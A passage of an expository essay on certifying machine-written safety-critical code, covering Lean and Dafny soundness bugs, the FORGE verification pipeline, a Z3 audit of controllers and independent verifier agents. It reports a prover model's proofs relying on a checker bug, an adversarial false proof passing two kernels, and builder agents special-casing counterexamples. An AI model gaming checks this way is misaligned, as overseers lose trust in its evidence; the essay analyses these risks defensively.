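One bug was in the ZIP archive reader, for which nobody had written any theorems. An archive records how much data it contains, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes made it crash. The round-trip theorem remained true because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed.

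The other fault was in the Lean runtime. When a program requested a block of memory whose size was close to the largest 64-bit number, the runtime added a few bytes for its own records, and the sum wrapped round to a tiny number. The program then wrote far more data into the resulting block than it could hold. This fault affected every version of Lean up to that point. Nobody has shown that it leads to a proof of False, as the reference-count fault does, but that difference would matter little to a user of lean-zip.

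Flight software would normally avoid this fault because it would not run on Lean's runtime. Engineers could prove a model of the limiter in Lean, write the limiter in C, show that it matches the model and compile it with CompCert. The runtime would then matter only because Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, uses it.

The programs that report Lean's results are another weak point. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines how researchers score models that write proofs. Before Lean 4.20.0, a tactic called `apply?` could report success even though the theorem had not passed the kernel's normal check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. The kernel had made no error, because it had never approved those theorems.

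Some of the other loopholes are documented features of Lean. A file can declare an axiom that states the desired theorem and then cite it. The tactic native_decide proves a statement by compiling and running a program, which adds Lean's whole compiler to the trusted base. Bugs in compiled code have already produced proofs of False. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend forbidding new axioms, banning or restricting native_decide, and listing the axioms behind every theorem. Comparator covers much of this, but they say it does not solve every problem.

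They also ran automatic checks on the theorem statements in five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases Lean could confirm the defect, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other. The variants overlap, so these counts are not error rates. Many warnings concerned Lean's arithmetic, in which 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and division by zero gives zero. If an engineer declares the limiter's command as a natural number and writes "a − 25 = 0" to mean that the command is exactly 25, the condition also holds for every smaller command. All three kernels would accept a proof of this.

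### Bugs in Dafny and its solver

Dafny has a much larger trusted base than Lean because it accepts its solver's answer without requiring a proof that a small kernel could check. The solver is usually Z3, which de Moura also created.

Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Dafny*, generated random programs whose correct verdict was known in advance. They found 31 bugs in the verifier and in the compilers that translate Dafny into other languages, and Dafny's developers confirmed all of them. The generated programs had no loops and did not modify shared memory, so the tests left out features that most real programs use. Other researchers have fuzzed Z3 and competing solvers directly and found hundreds of bugs, some of which produced wrong answers. If Z3 wrongly reports that no command can break the limiter's contract, Dafny accepts the faulty limiter.

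Nobody has published a search for bugs in Dafny like Selsam's in Lean, so the larger number of known bugs in Lean this summer doesn't mean Dafny is safer. Lean's small kernel makes it easier to identify exactly what went wrong and to check the same proof with another program.

### Better checkers

De Moura proposes using more kernels and keeping them up to date. He calls the Collatz fault an implementation bug, meaning that the rules of Lean's logic are still consistent but the program applied them wrongly. He argues that checking with an independent kernel still works, since Kumar's file relied on two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. Lean's developers have also promised more testing and more independent checkers.

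Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, that Lean's kernel does too much. It handles recursive types and functions itself, while Isabelle builds them from simpler principles, so a mistake in Isabelle's construction cannot create a false theorem. He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

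Paulson favours a design that dates from the 1970s. As he explains in *50 years of proof assistants*, the programming language prevents code outside the kernel from creating a theorem except by applying the logic's rules. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) reports that HOL Light, an assistant of this kind, has a kernel of a few hundred lines and that experts consider it extremely unlikely to produce a false theorem.

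The Collatz fault supports Paulson's argument, because a kernel that doesn't handle nested types can't have this fault. The reference-count fault does not, because even a simple kernel depends on the software that runs it. His design also has a drawback for certification, because it doesn't need to keep whole proofs, and a second kernel needs a stored proof to check. Lean, by contrast, can export each proof to a file that a second kernel, nanoda, can read.

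Supporters of verified checkers want a proof that the kernel is correct. According to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), researchers verified a version of HOL Light's kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a precise mathematical definition and a verified compiler. This closed gaps in the original, such as a language feature that let a user edit the text of a theorem after proving it. Candle, a complete verified implementation of HOL Light, followed in 2022, and its proof extends to the machine code. That would rule out a memory fault like the one in Lean's runtime. Kumar is one of Candle's four authors, so his false theorem also helped promote a rival design.

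Trusting Candle still requires trusting the hardware and HOL4, the separate proof assistant used to check Candle's own proof. It also requires trusting that Candle's logic, HOL, is consistent. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, any proof of that has to assume something stronger than HOL. *HOL in HOL* (2026) deals with such proofs. These doubts are much smaller than the chance of a missing check in unverified code, and Candle would be a sensible choice for a property as simple as the limiter's. However, it does not accept Lean proofs, so a team with a large Lean project would have to redo its work. Mario Carneiro and others are trying to verify lean4lean, but they have not finished some parts, including nested types.

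### Offering a Lean proof to a certifier

Suppose an applicant proved the limiter correct on 27 July 2026 with Lean 4.32.1 and a two-week-old copy of nanoda. The record shows two independent passes. A day later, each program was known to have a bug that could make it accept a false proof, and the official kernel had several more that nobody had yet reported. The limiter may well be correct, but the applicant can no longer cite those passes without rechecking the proof.

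Rechecking is easy if the applicant kept the exported proof, the trusted file with the contract, and the exact version of every tool. Rechecking something as small as the limiter would take seconds. If the applicant recorded only "verified in Lean", they can't tell which faults apply.

Qualification under DO-330 would probably not have found these bugs in advance, because none of the limiters used as test cases would contain a nested type with an unused parameter. The required review of known bugs is more useful. But qualification applies to a particular version, and Lean released four versions with kernel soundness fixes between 22 July and 21 August. An applicant would have to either requalify Lean with each new version or rely on an old one with published faults.

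A reasonable compromise is to claim formal credit only for the qualified version and run the newest kernels as an additional check. The applicant would then need to explain any disagreement between them before using the proof.

The applicant can also limit what the agent may submit. The Collatz file had to use a metaprogram to send its definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's normal processing of source code would have caught the error. A proof about the limiter needs only integers, comparisons and a few cases, so the applicant could reject any submission that contains a metaprogram, a new axiom or a new type. The filter would become part of the trusted base, but it checks for only a few simple features, and engineers can read the short proofs that pass.

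## Three formal verifiers applied to machine-written robot controllers

A sound kernel helps a certifier only if the theorem it checks is about the software that will run. Engineers write most control software in languages such as C and Java, which Lean and Dafny don't accept directly, so the program must be translated first. FORGE, a pipeline by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), automates the translation. A language model writes a robot controller in Java, and the pipeline extracts three mathematical models from the code. A different verifier checks each model, and the pipeline returns every failure to the language model for correction. Wei and colleagues describe the output as verification evidence relevant to standards such as DO-178C and as a step toward certification.

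### One requirement on its way through the pipeline

One of their test systems is the Last Response Engine (LRE), the safety controller of an underwater vehicle from Britain's National Oceanography Centre. It sits between the operator and the autopilot and has four modes. In operator mode it passes commands through, and in main mode it takes control at full speed. It slows down near an obstacle in high caution mode and steers away in collision avoidance mode. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, quote a requirement for this controller. The LRE must switch from operator mode to main mode when:

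- the speed is below 0.1 metres per second
- the nearest fixed obstacle is more than 300 mm away
- the nearest moving obstacle is more than 7,500 mm away
- the operator requests it
- the vehicle is outside the exclusion zones around objects

FORGE requires people to first write a separate entry for each constant, variable, event, condition and transition, which is why a controller with four modes has 51 requirements.

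Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the Java, starting with the class structure and finishing with the control logic. The code must follow a fixed layout, because the extractor works by recognising patterns. An outer "if" selects the current mode, inner ones list that mode's transitions in order of priority, and conditions get names beforehand. Wei and colleagues don't print a complete trace of one requirement, so the following draft is an illustration based on their rules. Suppose that the model forgets the operator's request:

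```
boolean clear = speed < 0.1 && fixedDist > 300
             && movingDist > 7500 && !inZone;

if (mode == OPERATOR) {
    if (event instanceof OperatorCommand) {
        passToAutopilot();
    } else if (clear) {
        mode = MAIN;
    }
}
```

The draft compiles and passes a coverage check, which looks for requirements without code and code without requirements. The language model itself wrote the list that the check relies on to match code to requirements. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the check finds missing implementations but not incorrect ones.

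The extractor turns the Java into a state machine in RoboChart, a notation for robot software. It records each transition as a source, a trigger, a condition and a target. Here the source is operator mode, there is no trigger, the condition is "clear" and the target is main mode. FORGE generates the input for two of the verifiers, FDR4 and Isabelle, from this state machine, and the input for the third, Dafny, directly from the parsed Java.

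For this transition, the Dafny contract requires the LRE to end up in main mode if it is in operator mode and "clear" is true. Dafny rejects the draft because an operator command takes the earlier branch and leaves the mode unchanged. FORGE sends the language model a record with the failed clause, the Java lines responsible and an instruction to make the transition depend on a distinguishing event. The model changes the condition to "the event is a request for main mode, and clear is true", and Dafny accepts the revision.

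The correction happens to restore the missing part of the requirement, but the requirement was not part of Dafny's input. FORGE's template builds the contract from the Java code, so if the model had generated 750 instead of 7,500, the contract would also contain 750 and the proof would succeed. A developer reviewing the code might notice the error.

### What each verifier can and cannot detect

Dafny checks transitions one at a time, so it can't detect whether the controller as a whole gets stuck. FDR4 can, because it explores every reachable state of a model written in CSP, a notation for processes that interact through events. It checks for deadlock, where the controller accepts no further event, and divergence, where it keeps switching internally without ever accepting one. For example, two modes could cause a divergence if the transitions between them had no triggers and the conditions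 on both transitions held at once.

An exhaustive search needs variables with small ranges. In FORGE, variables that behave like true-or-false values range from 0 to 1. Wei and colleagues' related pipeline, RADIANT, replaces concrete conditions with true-or-false variables so that FDR4 can handle them. After such a replacement, FDR4 can't distinguish a limit of 7,500 mm from one of 750 mm.

Isabelle works on formulas instead of exploring states. It proves that every mode has an available operation and that each operation preserves the stated invariants. This can take little work. The proof in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) that the LRE is free of deadlock has two steps, and a tool found the second automatically. The same paper names collision with underwater structures as a key hazard. Deadlock freedom doesn't show that the vehicle avoids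 such collisions, since an LRE that stayed in operator mode forever and accepted every command would also be free of deadlock.

Wei and colleagues list which defects each verifier detects:

| Defect | Dafny | FDR4 | Isabelle | Correction sent to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A transition breaks its contract | yes | no | no | Make it depend on a distinguishing event |
| A mode accepts no event | no | yes | no | Add a transition triggered by an event |
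| Endless internal switching | no | yes | no | Add a trigger to break the cycle |
| A mode has no operation in the formal model | no | no | yes | Add an idle step |
| An operation breaks an invariant | no | no | yes | Change the update |
| The obligation is trivially true | no | no | no | Write a real obligation |

A separate audit covers the last row. It was needed because FORGE's original templates produced contracts and invariants that were simply "true", which any program satisfies. The audit checks only for those two patterns, so it doesn't catch obligations that are weak but not simply "true".

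The table has no row for a wrong number or a misread requirement, and all three verifiers could miss either one.

The best-documented case of a defect that only Isabelle found is closer to a false reject than to a caught fault. The Chemical Detector, a robot that searches for gas leaks, has a final mode in which it does nothing. Dafny and FDR4 accepted this mode, but Isabelle's proof failed because the mode had no operation. Wei and colleagues call the Java behaviour benign, and the correction added an idle step so that the proof would succeed.

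Some corrections could do harm. For example, if Dafny rejects the transition into collision avoidance, the model might make that transition wait for a particular event. The proof would then succeed, but if the requirement was to evade whenever a collision threatens, the vehicle may now react too late.

### Results on three robots

Wei and colleagues compared the full loop with two reduced versions. One generated each program in a single pass with no feedback, and the other gave the model feedback about compilation and extraction but withheld the verifiers' results. A run passed if all three verifiers accepted the program and the audit found nothing.

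| | SRanger (ground robot) | LRE | Chemical Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Modes | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| Passed with the full loop | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed in a single pass | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Passed without verifier feedback | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The full loop needed two or three iterations each time, with a median of two for every system. The checks took about 1 to 15 minutes per run, not counting the time the model spent writing.

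The 30 failures in a single pass are weaker evidence of the verifiers' value than the total suggests. All ten Chemical Detector programs failed to compile, so the verifiers played no part in those failures. All ten SRanger programs contained a clock name that clashed with a reserved word, which is a problem with the translation into the verifiers' languages, not with the robot's behaviour. The best evidence that the verifiers are useful comes from the LRE, where nine of the ten programs compiled and Dafny rejected every one that reached it.

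In the 15 runs without verifier feedback, Dafny rejected 11 of the final programs, FDR4 seven and Isabelle five. Six programs failed only Dafny and two failed only Isabelle. FDR4 never rejected a program that both other verifiers accepted, so removing it would not have changed any overall verdict in this experiment.

These comparisons show that the model repairs the problems the verifiers report, but they don't show that the finished controllers meet their requirements, because none of the experiments ran the controllers against independent tests or compared them with the published model of the LRE. In the VCG experiments with Dafny, between 11 and 15 percent of fully verified programs failed hidden tests, and the corresponding figure for FORGE is unknown.

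The sample is also small. The 15 successes are repeated runs on three systems from a single family, for which Wei and colleagues tuned the extractor, and Claude wrote all the code. Even 15 independent successes from one large population of controllers would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 percent at 95 percent confidence. Other people designed the robots, but Wei and colleagues wrote the structured requirements and the prompts, which they describe as a considerable effort. Those requirements already name the modes and transitions, so much of the design was finished before Claude wrote any Java.

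### Do the extracted models match the Java?

All three verdicts are about extracted models, so they apply to the Java only if the extraction preserved its meaning. A test script confirms that the pipeline produces identical models from identical code, but a faulty translation could pass this test by making the same error every time. Trace files let a reviewer follow each result back to the Java and the requirement. Wei and colleagues say that neither the test script nor the trace files establish that a model means the same as the code, and they leave an argument for this equivalence to future work.

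It would be a large argument because, by their counts, the scripts and templates that produce the models total about 9,200 lines, 15 times the length of the LRE. Rideau and Leroy's register-allocation validator, by comparison, has 350 lines and a machine-checked proof.

The three verifiers also give less protection than three independent checks would, because they share inputs. If the parser lost the condition about exclusion zones, all three models would describe a vehicle that may enter main mode inside a zone. This behavior creates no deadlock, and the Dafny contract would also lack the condition, so all three verifiers could pass. An error in the next step, from parsed Java to RoboChart, would affect both FDR4 and Isabelle.

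As with the limiter, the proofs could fail to account for the value "not a number". If a faulty sonar returns it, a test for a nearby obstacle is false, and a controller that relies on that test to leave main mode continues at full speed.

With little effort, engineers could partly check the extractor by running the Java and the extracted state machine on the same random sequences of events and comparing their modes after each step. They could also plant faults in the Java, such as changing 7,500 to 750, and record which ones the verifiers detect. Both experiments would give an assessor some evidence about the extractor, though neither would prove it correct.

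Even a faithful model of the Java code does not cover how that code is executed. Java normally runs on a virtual machine, which may compile parts of the program while it runs and pause it to reclaim memory, and none of the three verifiers checks this behavior. FORGE also has no counterpart to CompCert to provide the evidence about compilation that DO-333 requires.

### What certification would still need

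Wei and colleagues considered having the model write RoboChart directly and generating C from it, but rejected this partly because the C generator would itself need qualification. In FORGE, the translation chain only analyses the Java that the developer ships, so an applicant who claimed credit for its verdicts would need only the lighter qualification for verification tools.

By their own account, certification would also require:

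- qualification of the tools, with an argument that the translations preserve meaning
- validation of the requirements, including whether 7,500 mm is a safe distance
- independence
- evidence about the development process
- configuration management
- review of an assurance case

Work on the assurance case could start from *ACCESS* (2024), which built one for the same vehicle around a RoboChart model. The traces from FORGE could link its results to such a case.

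Independence looks harder to achieve because one language model writes both the code and the list that maps it to the requirements, and FORGE derives the contracts from that same code. The model also corrects its code using feedback from the verifiers that supply the final evidence. One or two rounds of correction weaken independence, though far less than training on thousands of verdicts would.

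Wei and colleagues advertise that developers never have to read the formal models, but they also say that an assurance engineer should review the evidence. That engineer would have to read the contracts and lemmas to know what the verifiers proved, so the design moves this work from developers to the engineer.

### Steel-rolling controllers checked with Z3

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) audited controllers for a simulated steel mill that thins a hot slab in a series of passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 174 such controllers in Python, in a search guided by their simulator scores. The audit, which played no part in the search, checked them against 11 properties that people had written from knowledge of the process.

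A translator converts each program into formulas for Z3, the solver that Dafny also uses. Where the translator can't follow the code, the audit runs the program on 207 test inputs instead. The table shows eight of the properties:

| Property | Proved | Refuted by Z3 | Only tested | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rolls below the target thickness | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never exceeds the reduction limit per pass | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
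| Never chooses a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thicker slab, no smaller reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Smaller grains in the steel, no shorter wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Higher force, no higher speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Wait responds to temperature or grain size | 0 | 0 | 174 | 26 |
| Speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |

The perfect score on the first three rows reflects the simulator more than the programs. The simulator gives each controller a list of permitted reductions, and Z3 proves that anything on the list satisfies the property. Tests check that the programs choose from the list, but the simulator enforces the list whatever they choose. None of the properties covers the resulting forces. The best-scoring controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, although Z3 had proved all three safety properties for it.

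The audit also shows how an unfaithful translation can produce a false proof. An early version of the translator kept a variable's old value whenever it couldn't follow a new assignment. For the best controller, Z3 therefore analysed a program that always chose a reduction of zero, and proved that thicker slabs never get smaller reductions. The real program reduces a 7.00 mm slab by 2.0 mm and a 7.05 mm slab by only 0.7 mm. The proof was correct for the formulas Z3 received, but those formulas didn't match the program. The same fault produced invalid proofs for 63 programs in all, and the 207 tests also missed the best controller's violation. Siboni and colleagues corrected the translator to treat such values as unknown, and Z3 could then prove this property for none of the programs. FORGE's extractor does the same kind of translation.

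The safety properties also allowed a controller to stop making progress. In a task to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm, the best program reached 5.400015 mm. The remaining reduction of 3.400015 mm was just over the permitted 3.4 mm, so the program skipped its finishing step and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulated mill ignores requests below 1 mm, so the program repeated the request until the run ended. Siboni and colleagues note that a one-line property would have flagged this by requiring a reduction of at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill permits a 1 mm pass.

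FORGE could use properties of this kind, written by people who know the machine and stored where the language model cannot access them. For the LRE, an engineer might require that the controller never switch from operator mode to main mode while a moving obstacle is within 7,500 mm. If Dafny checked that property against a faithful model of the Java, a program that used 750 instead of 7,500 would fail.

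## An independent verifier for software built by coding agents

Keeping properties where the model can't read or edit them follows an old engineering rule that whoever makes a product should not be its only judge. US nuclear law has a version of this rule, reproduced in *Design Control*, a guide for Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors by Lara, Tifft and colleagues. People other than the original designers must check a reactor's safety-related design, although they may work for the same organisation. DO-178C attaches a similar condition to 33 of its 71 level A objectives.

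### Three kinds of independence

IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, publishes standard 1012 on verification and validation. The 2004 edition, issued by IEEE (2005), divides independence into three parts:

- Technical: the verifiers take no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools, or test any they share with the developers.
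- Managerial: a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial: a separate organisation controls the budget, so the developers can't cut the verification short by diverting its money.

Regulations generally require all three for software whose failure could kill people. In a weaker form, a company verifies its own software with different staff, but IEEE warns that they may share the assumptions that hid an error from the developers. The NRC's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* endorsed this edition for nuclear safety software in 2013, with exceptions. The current edition dates from August 2025 (IEEE, 2025).

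Separation also slows feedback. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a review of Space Shuttle software, reports that in the US Air Force's experience, independent teams found errors that everyone else would have missed, but the further a team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers.

Sion and April adapt the three parts of independence to coding agents. For technical independence, the verifying agent must not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and it may run on a different model. For managerial independence, the loop that runs the builder must not start, configure or stop the verifier. Financial independence becomes independence of incentive, because an agent has no budget to protect but may have been rewarded for getting software released.

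### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Working separately doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the experiment with 27 versions of one program that Butler and Finelli cited against voting. Students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

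The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. If pᵢ is the probability that version i fails on an input, and the versions fail independently, then

P(no version fails) = P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

P(exactly one fails) = P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

P(more than one fails) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

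Given the measured failure rates, this predicts that two or more versions would fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight versions failed at once on two of the inputs.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested whether the angle between them was 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. One of their hypotheses is that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the ones that many people make.

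They caution that this result comes from a single problem, and that several versions may still be more reliable than one. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton that found useful gains even without independence.

The same arithmetic applies to verifiers. Suppose that two verifiers each examine 1,000 faulty programs and each misses 100 of them:

| How the misses are related | Faulty programs that both miss |
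|---|---|
| Independent | 10 |
| Half of each verifier's misses are faults that neither can detect, the rest independent | about 53 |
| Identical | 100 |

In the last case, the second verifier catches no faults that the first misses, although it performs as well on its own as before. In the middle case, the pair misses five times as many faults as it would if the verifiers failed independently. An adversarial producer can cause both verifiers to miss the same fault more often than chance would predict, as with the false Lean proof that passed two kernels.

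Two agents running on one model have the same training data, so we should expect them to miss some of the same faults. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a way to measure such overlap between programs and applies it to twelve models, 224 problems and five programming languages. An applicant who claims that two AI verifiers fail independently would need a similar measurement for those verifiers.

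### A contract, two phases and a counterexample

Sion and April assign three roles. The builder writes the program, the verifier produces evidence about it, and a person decides what the evidence must show and whether it is good enough. The builder's own tests never count as evidence by themselves. The verifier must not fix the defects it finds, because it would become a second builder with the same incentives as the first.

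Before anyone writes code, a person approves a Verification Contract. This is broader than the contracts that Dafny checks, since it lists falsifiable claims for each requirement, the evidence needed for each claim, and any open questions. For the elevator limiter it might read:

- Claims: a command within 25 degrees of zero passes through unchanged, and a larger one comes back as 25 or −25 degrees, whichever has the same sign.
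- Evidence: a proof for all ordinary numbers, random tests on the flight computer, and tests that detect every small change to the code.
- Open question: what should the limiter return for "not a number"?

An agent may draft this contract, but the builder can't adjust its claims to suit the code, which doesn't exist yet. People review the contract instead of the code, so review time depends on the number of requirements and risks rather than on how much code the agent writes.

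Verification then has two phases. In phase A, the verifier receives the specification, the contract and the function's name and inputs, but not its code. It writes tests and general properties, which are then frozen. Because it hasn't seen the 30 in the builder's code, it can't copy that value into its tests, but it could still misread the specification in the same way as the builder.

In phase B, the verifier can read the code but cannot change it or the frozen tests. It adds tests after looking for weaknesses that can be found only by reading the code. For example, it can fuzz around the boundaries it finds there. For a critical claim, a formal proof can replace tests.

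If a test fails, the builder receives a counterexample, such as "a command of 28 degrees returned 28, which violates the 25-degree limit", but not the test, the underlying property or a suggested fix. The verifier then reruns all the frozen evidence on the repaired program. A builder could still add a special case for 28, but testing the property on many other commands would probably expose it. Each counterexample also reveals something about the hidden tests, so it makes sense to limit the number of rounds, as Sion and April do.

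### Mutation testing

Phase B relies on mutation testing, which automates the planted-fault method. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. A copy, called a mutant, is "killed" if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants killed, not counting mutants that behave exactly like the original.

The five-test suite for the limiter, with commands of −40, −10, 0, 10 and 40, gives these results on changes to the correct code:

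| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Return 30 instead of 25 for large commands | killed by 40 |
| Return 0 instead of a | killed by 10 |
| a > 25 becomes a > 30 | survives |
| a < −25 becomes a < −30 | survives |
| a > 25 becomes a ≥ 25 | same behaviour, not counted |

The suite has full structural coverage, but its mutation score is only 50 percent. The two surviving mutants show that the verifier should add tests at 28 and −28. Deciding which mutants behave like the original can be hard in larger programs, and by Rice's theorem no tool can always do it.

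### The study

Sion and April tested part of this framework on three small Python services, each with ten requirements. They wrote the first, which manages documents and payments, and planted 14 faults in it. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote a room-booking service with 17 faults, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote an equipment-loan service with 15. Each fault was one local edit that passed a small set of visible tests and failed a hidden set.

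For each service, Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the specification and the visible tests, then wrote its own program and its own tests. A verifier in a fresh context, either the same model or GPT-5.5, wrote separate tests. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty version, not counting tests that also failed on the correct one. With 46 faults and five runs, each approach could make 230 detections. The service columns convert the published percentages into counts:

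| Source of the tests | Documents (70) | Booking (85) | Loans (75) | All (230) | All, after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 54 | 72 | 70 | 196 | 196 |
| Fresh verifier, phase A only | 59 | 80 | 70 | 209 | 216 |
| Fresh verifier, phase B only | 64 | 82 | 70 | 216 | 219 |
| Fresh verifier, both phases | 65 | 85 | 70 | 220 | 221 |
| GPT-5.5 verifier, both phases | 51 | 78 | 68 | 197 | 200 |

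The correction concerns the harness, the software that ran the tests. It called every test function without arguments, so any test that needed arguments failed on every program, including correct ones. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. They noticed it after a builder rejected the resulting counterexamples and explained the cause.

Before the main runs, Sion and April registered two hypotheses. One was that the fresh verifier, using both phases, would detect more faults than the builder's tests. Of the 46 faults, the verifier detected 11 more often than the builder's tests did, the builder's tests detected one more often, and the other 34 were ties. If the two were equally good, each of the 12 untied faults would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would be 26/4,096,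 or about 0.006. Correcting for testing two hypotheses does not change this figure.

The builder's tests usually missed planted faults because the builder had implemented a subtle rule correctly but hadn't written a test for it. In the payment service, for example, a key identifies a repeated payment request so that the customer isn't charged twice. The key should belong to the user, but one planted fault tied it to the login session, and a similar fault affected the markers for paging through documents. The builder's tests missed both faults in every run, while the fresh verifier made six of the ten possible detections.

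Phase A made 213 of the two-phase verifier's 220 detections, including 186 that phase B also made and 27 that it missed. Phase B alone made the other seven. Phase A also identified ambiguities that the builder never mentioned, such as whether an empty payment key is valid.

The other hypothesis was that changing the verifier's provider would make a difference. It did, but the verifier from the different provider, GPT-5.5, did worse. The Claude verifier detected 13 of the faults more often than GPT-5.5 did, and there were none that GPT-5.5 detected more often. Sion and April note that they compared only one pair of models, so the difference could reflect how good each model was at writing tests rather than the value of using a different provider.

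They also tested GPT-5.5 as a replacement for the Claude verifier, not alongside it, although the usual argument for diversity is that two verifiers together catch more. The published counts suggest that using both would have added few detections. The Claude verifier missed ten of the 230 possible detections. Five of these were a single loan-service fault that it missed in every run. GPT-5.5 must also have missed that fault every time, since it detected no fault more often than Claude did, so adding it could have gained at most five detections. The builder's tests and both single-phase verifiers missed the loan fault in every run too, bringing the total to 25 misses in 25 attempts, which is the kind of shared failure that Knight and Leveson found.

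### From Python services to flight software

These results are hard to apply to certification, mainly because all 15 of the builder's programs passed every visible and hidden test, so the verifiers never had a real defect to find. The study measured whether the tests would detect a planted fault. That is useful for maintenance, when an agent may later break a rule that nobody tested. But it doesn't show how often a fresh verifier catches a misunderstanding in the builder's own code, which is the main reason to want independence, or how often a faulty program would be released.

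Planted faults may also be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. The median mutation score was 95.2 percent for the builder's tests and 96.6 percent for GPT-5.5's, yet neither suite reliably detected the faults in the payment service. Mutation testing makes small changes to individual lines, which don't necessarily resemble a mistake about which user or session owns a key. Tests for flight software could likewise get a high mutation score and still miss a misunderstanding about how two functions interact.

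It is also unclear how much of the verifier's advantage came from independence. The two-phase verifier used about 126,000 extra tokens (units of text) per run and was shown up to six mutants that its tests had missed. No condition gave the builder both the same token budget and the same help improving its tests. Phase A is better evidence that a fresh viewpoint helps, because the verifier in that phase saw neither the code nor any mutants and still made 13 more detections than the builder. However, that verifier also spent additional effort.

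Three web-style services are very different from an aircraft elevator controller, whose design must account for timing limits, hardware faults and the physical aircraft. The main comparison depended on only 12 faults, and the loan service showed no advantage. I take the result as a good reason not to accept the builder's tests alone, but as weak evidence about how much a second agent adds to certification.

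Giving the verifier a fresh context doesn't make it independent in the standards' sense either. One company could still run and pay for both agents, using the same model for each, which would resemble IEEE's weaker, internal form of verification. The nuclear rule requires different "individuals or groups" and was written with people in mind. An authority would have to decide whether a second conversation with the same model counts as a different individual.

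### A report for each requirement, or a gate

Sion and April propose a report that labels each requirement verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, instead of giving the whole program a single pass or fail. The report also lists the techniques used, the strength of the evidence and what it doesn't cover. In their example report, the rule that users can read only their own documents is verified. The rule against double payments is violated, with a counterexample in which a request times out and the retry creates a second payment. Simultaneous retries across several servers are not verified because the test environment can't reproduce them.

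A report on the limiter could show that the proof covers ordinary numbers but not NaN ("not a number") values, and that nobody has measured the execution time. A plain pass would hide both gaps. Sion and April also avoid a single trust score because there is no empirical basis for combining a proof, a mutation score and random tests into one number.

Their results show that if any failed test had automatically blocked release, the two-phase verifier's tests would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. With the harness fixed, they would still have blocked eight. Genuinely wrong oracles made up only 0.7 to 2.3 percent of the verifiers' tests, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. Excluding every test that failed on the reference program reduces the number of blocked programs to two, but a real project has no reference program known to be correct. Engineers who repeatedly see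 an automatic gate block good software will learn to override it.

There is still a strong case for a pass/fail gate. The authority must approve the design or refuse it, and an applicant either satisfies a DO-178C objective or doesn't. A threshold fixed in advance is also harder to dismiss than a report of "partial verification" the week before delivery. The National Academies' review warns that critical deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to reduce independent verification when they need more of it. And if agents produce hundreds of changes a day, people may skim the reports as they already skim the code.

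A project can have both if the gate can block a release but not approve one. A violated claim or missing evidence stops the release, and only a named person can overrule a disputed test, with written reasons. Even if nothing blocks the release, someone has to read the list of what was not verified and accept the risk before the software is released. Sion and April's illustrative report already puts a "block" verdict above the details, and their framework bases its recommendation on thresholds in the contract.

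However, neither the contract nor the report has been tested. In the study, the verifiers worked directly from the specification, and nobody used a report to make a release decision. Sion and April say a user study is needed to find out whether such reports lead to better decisions than ordinary test results do.
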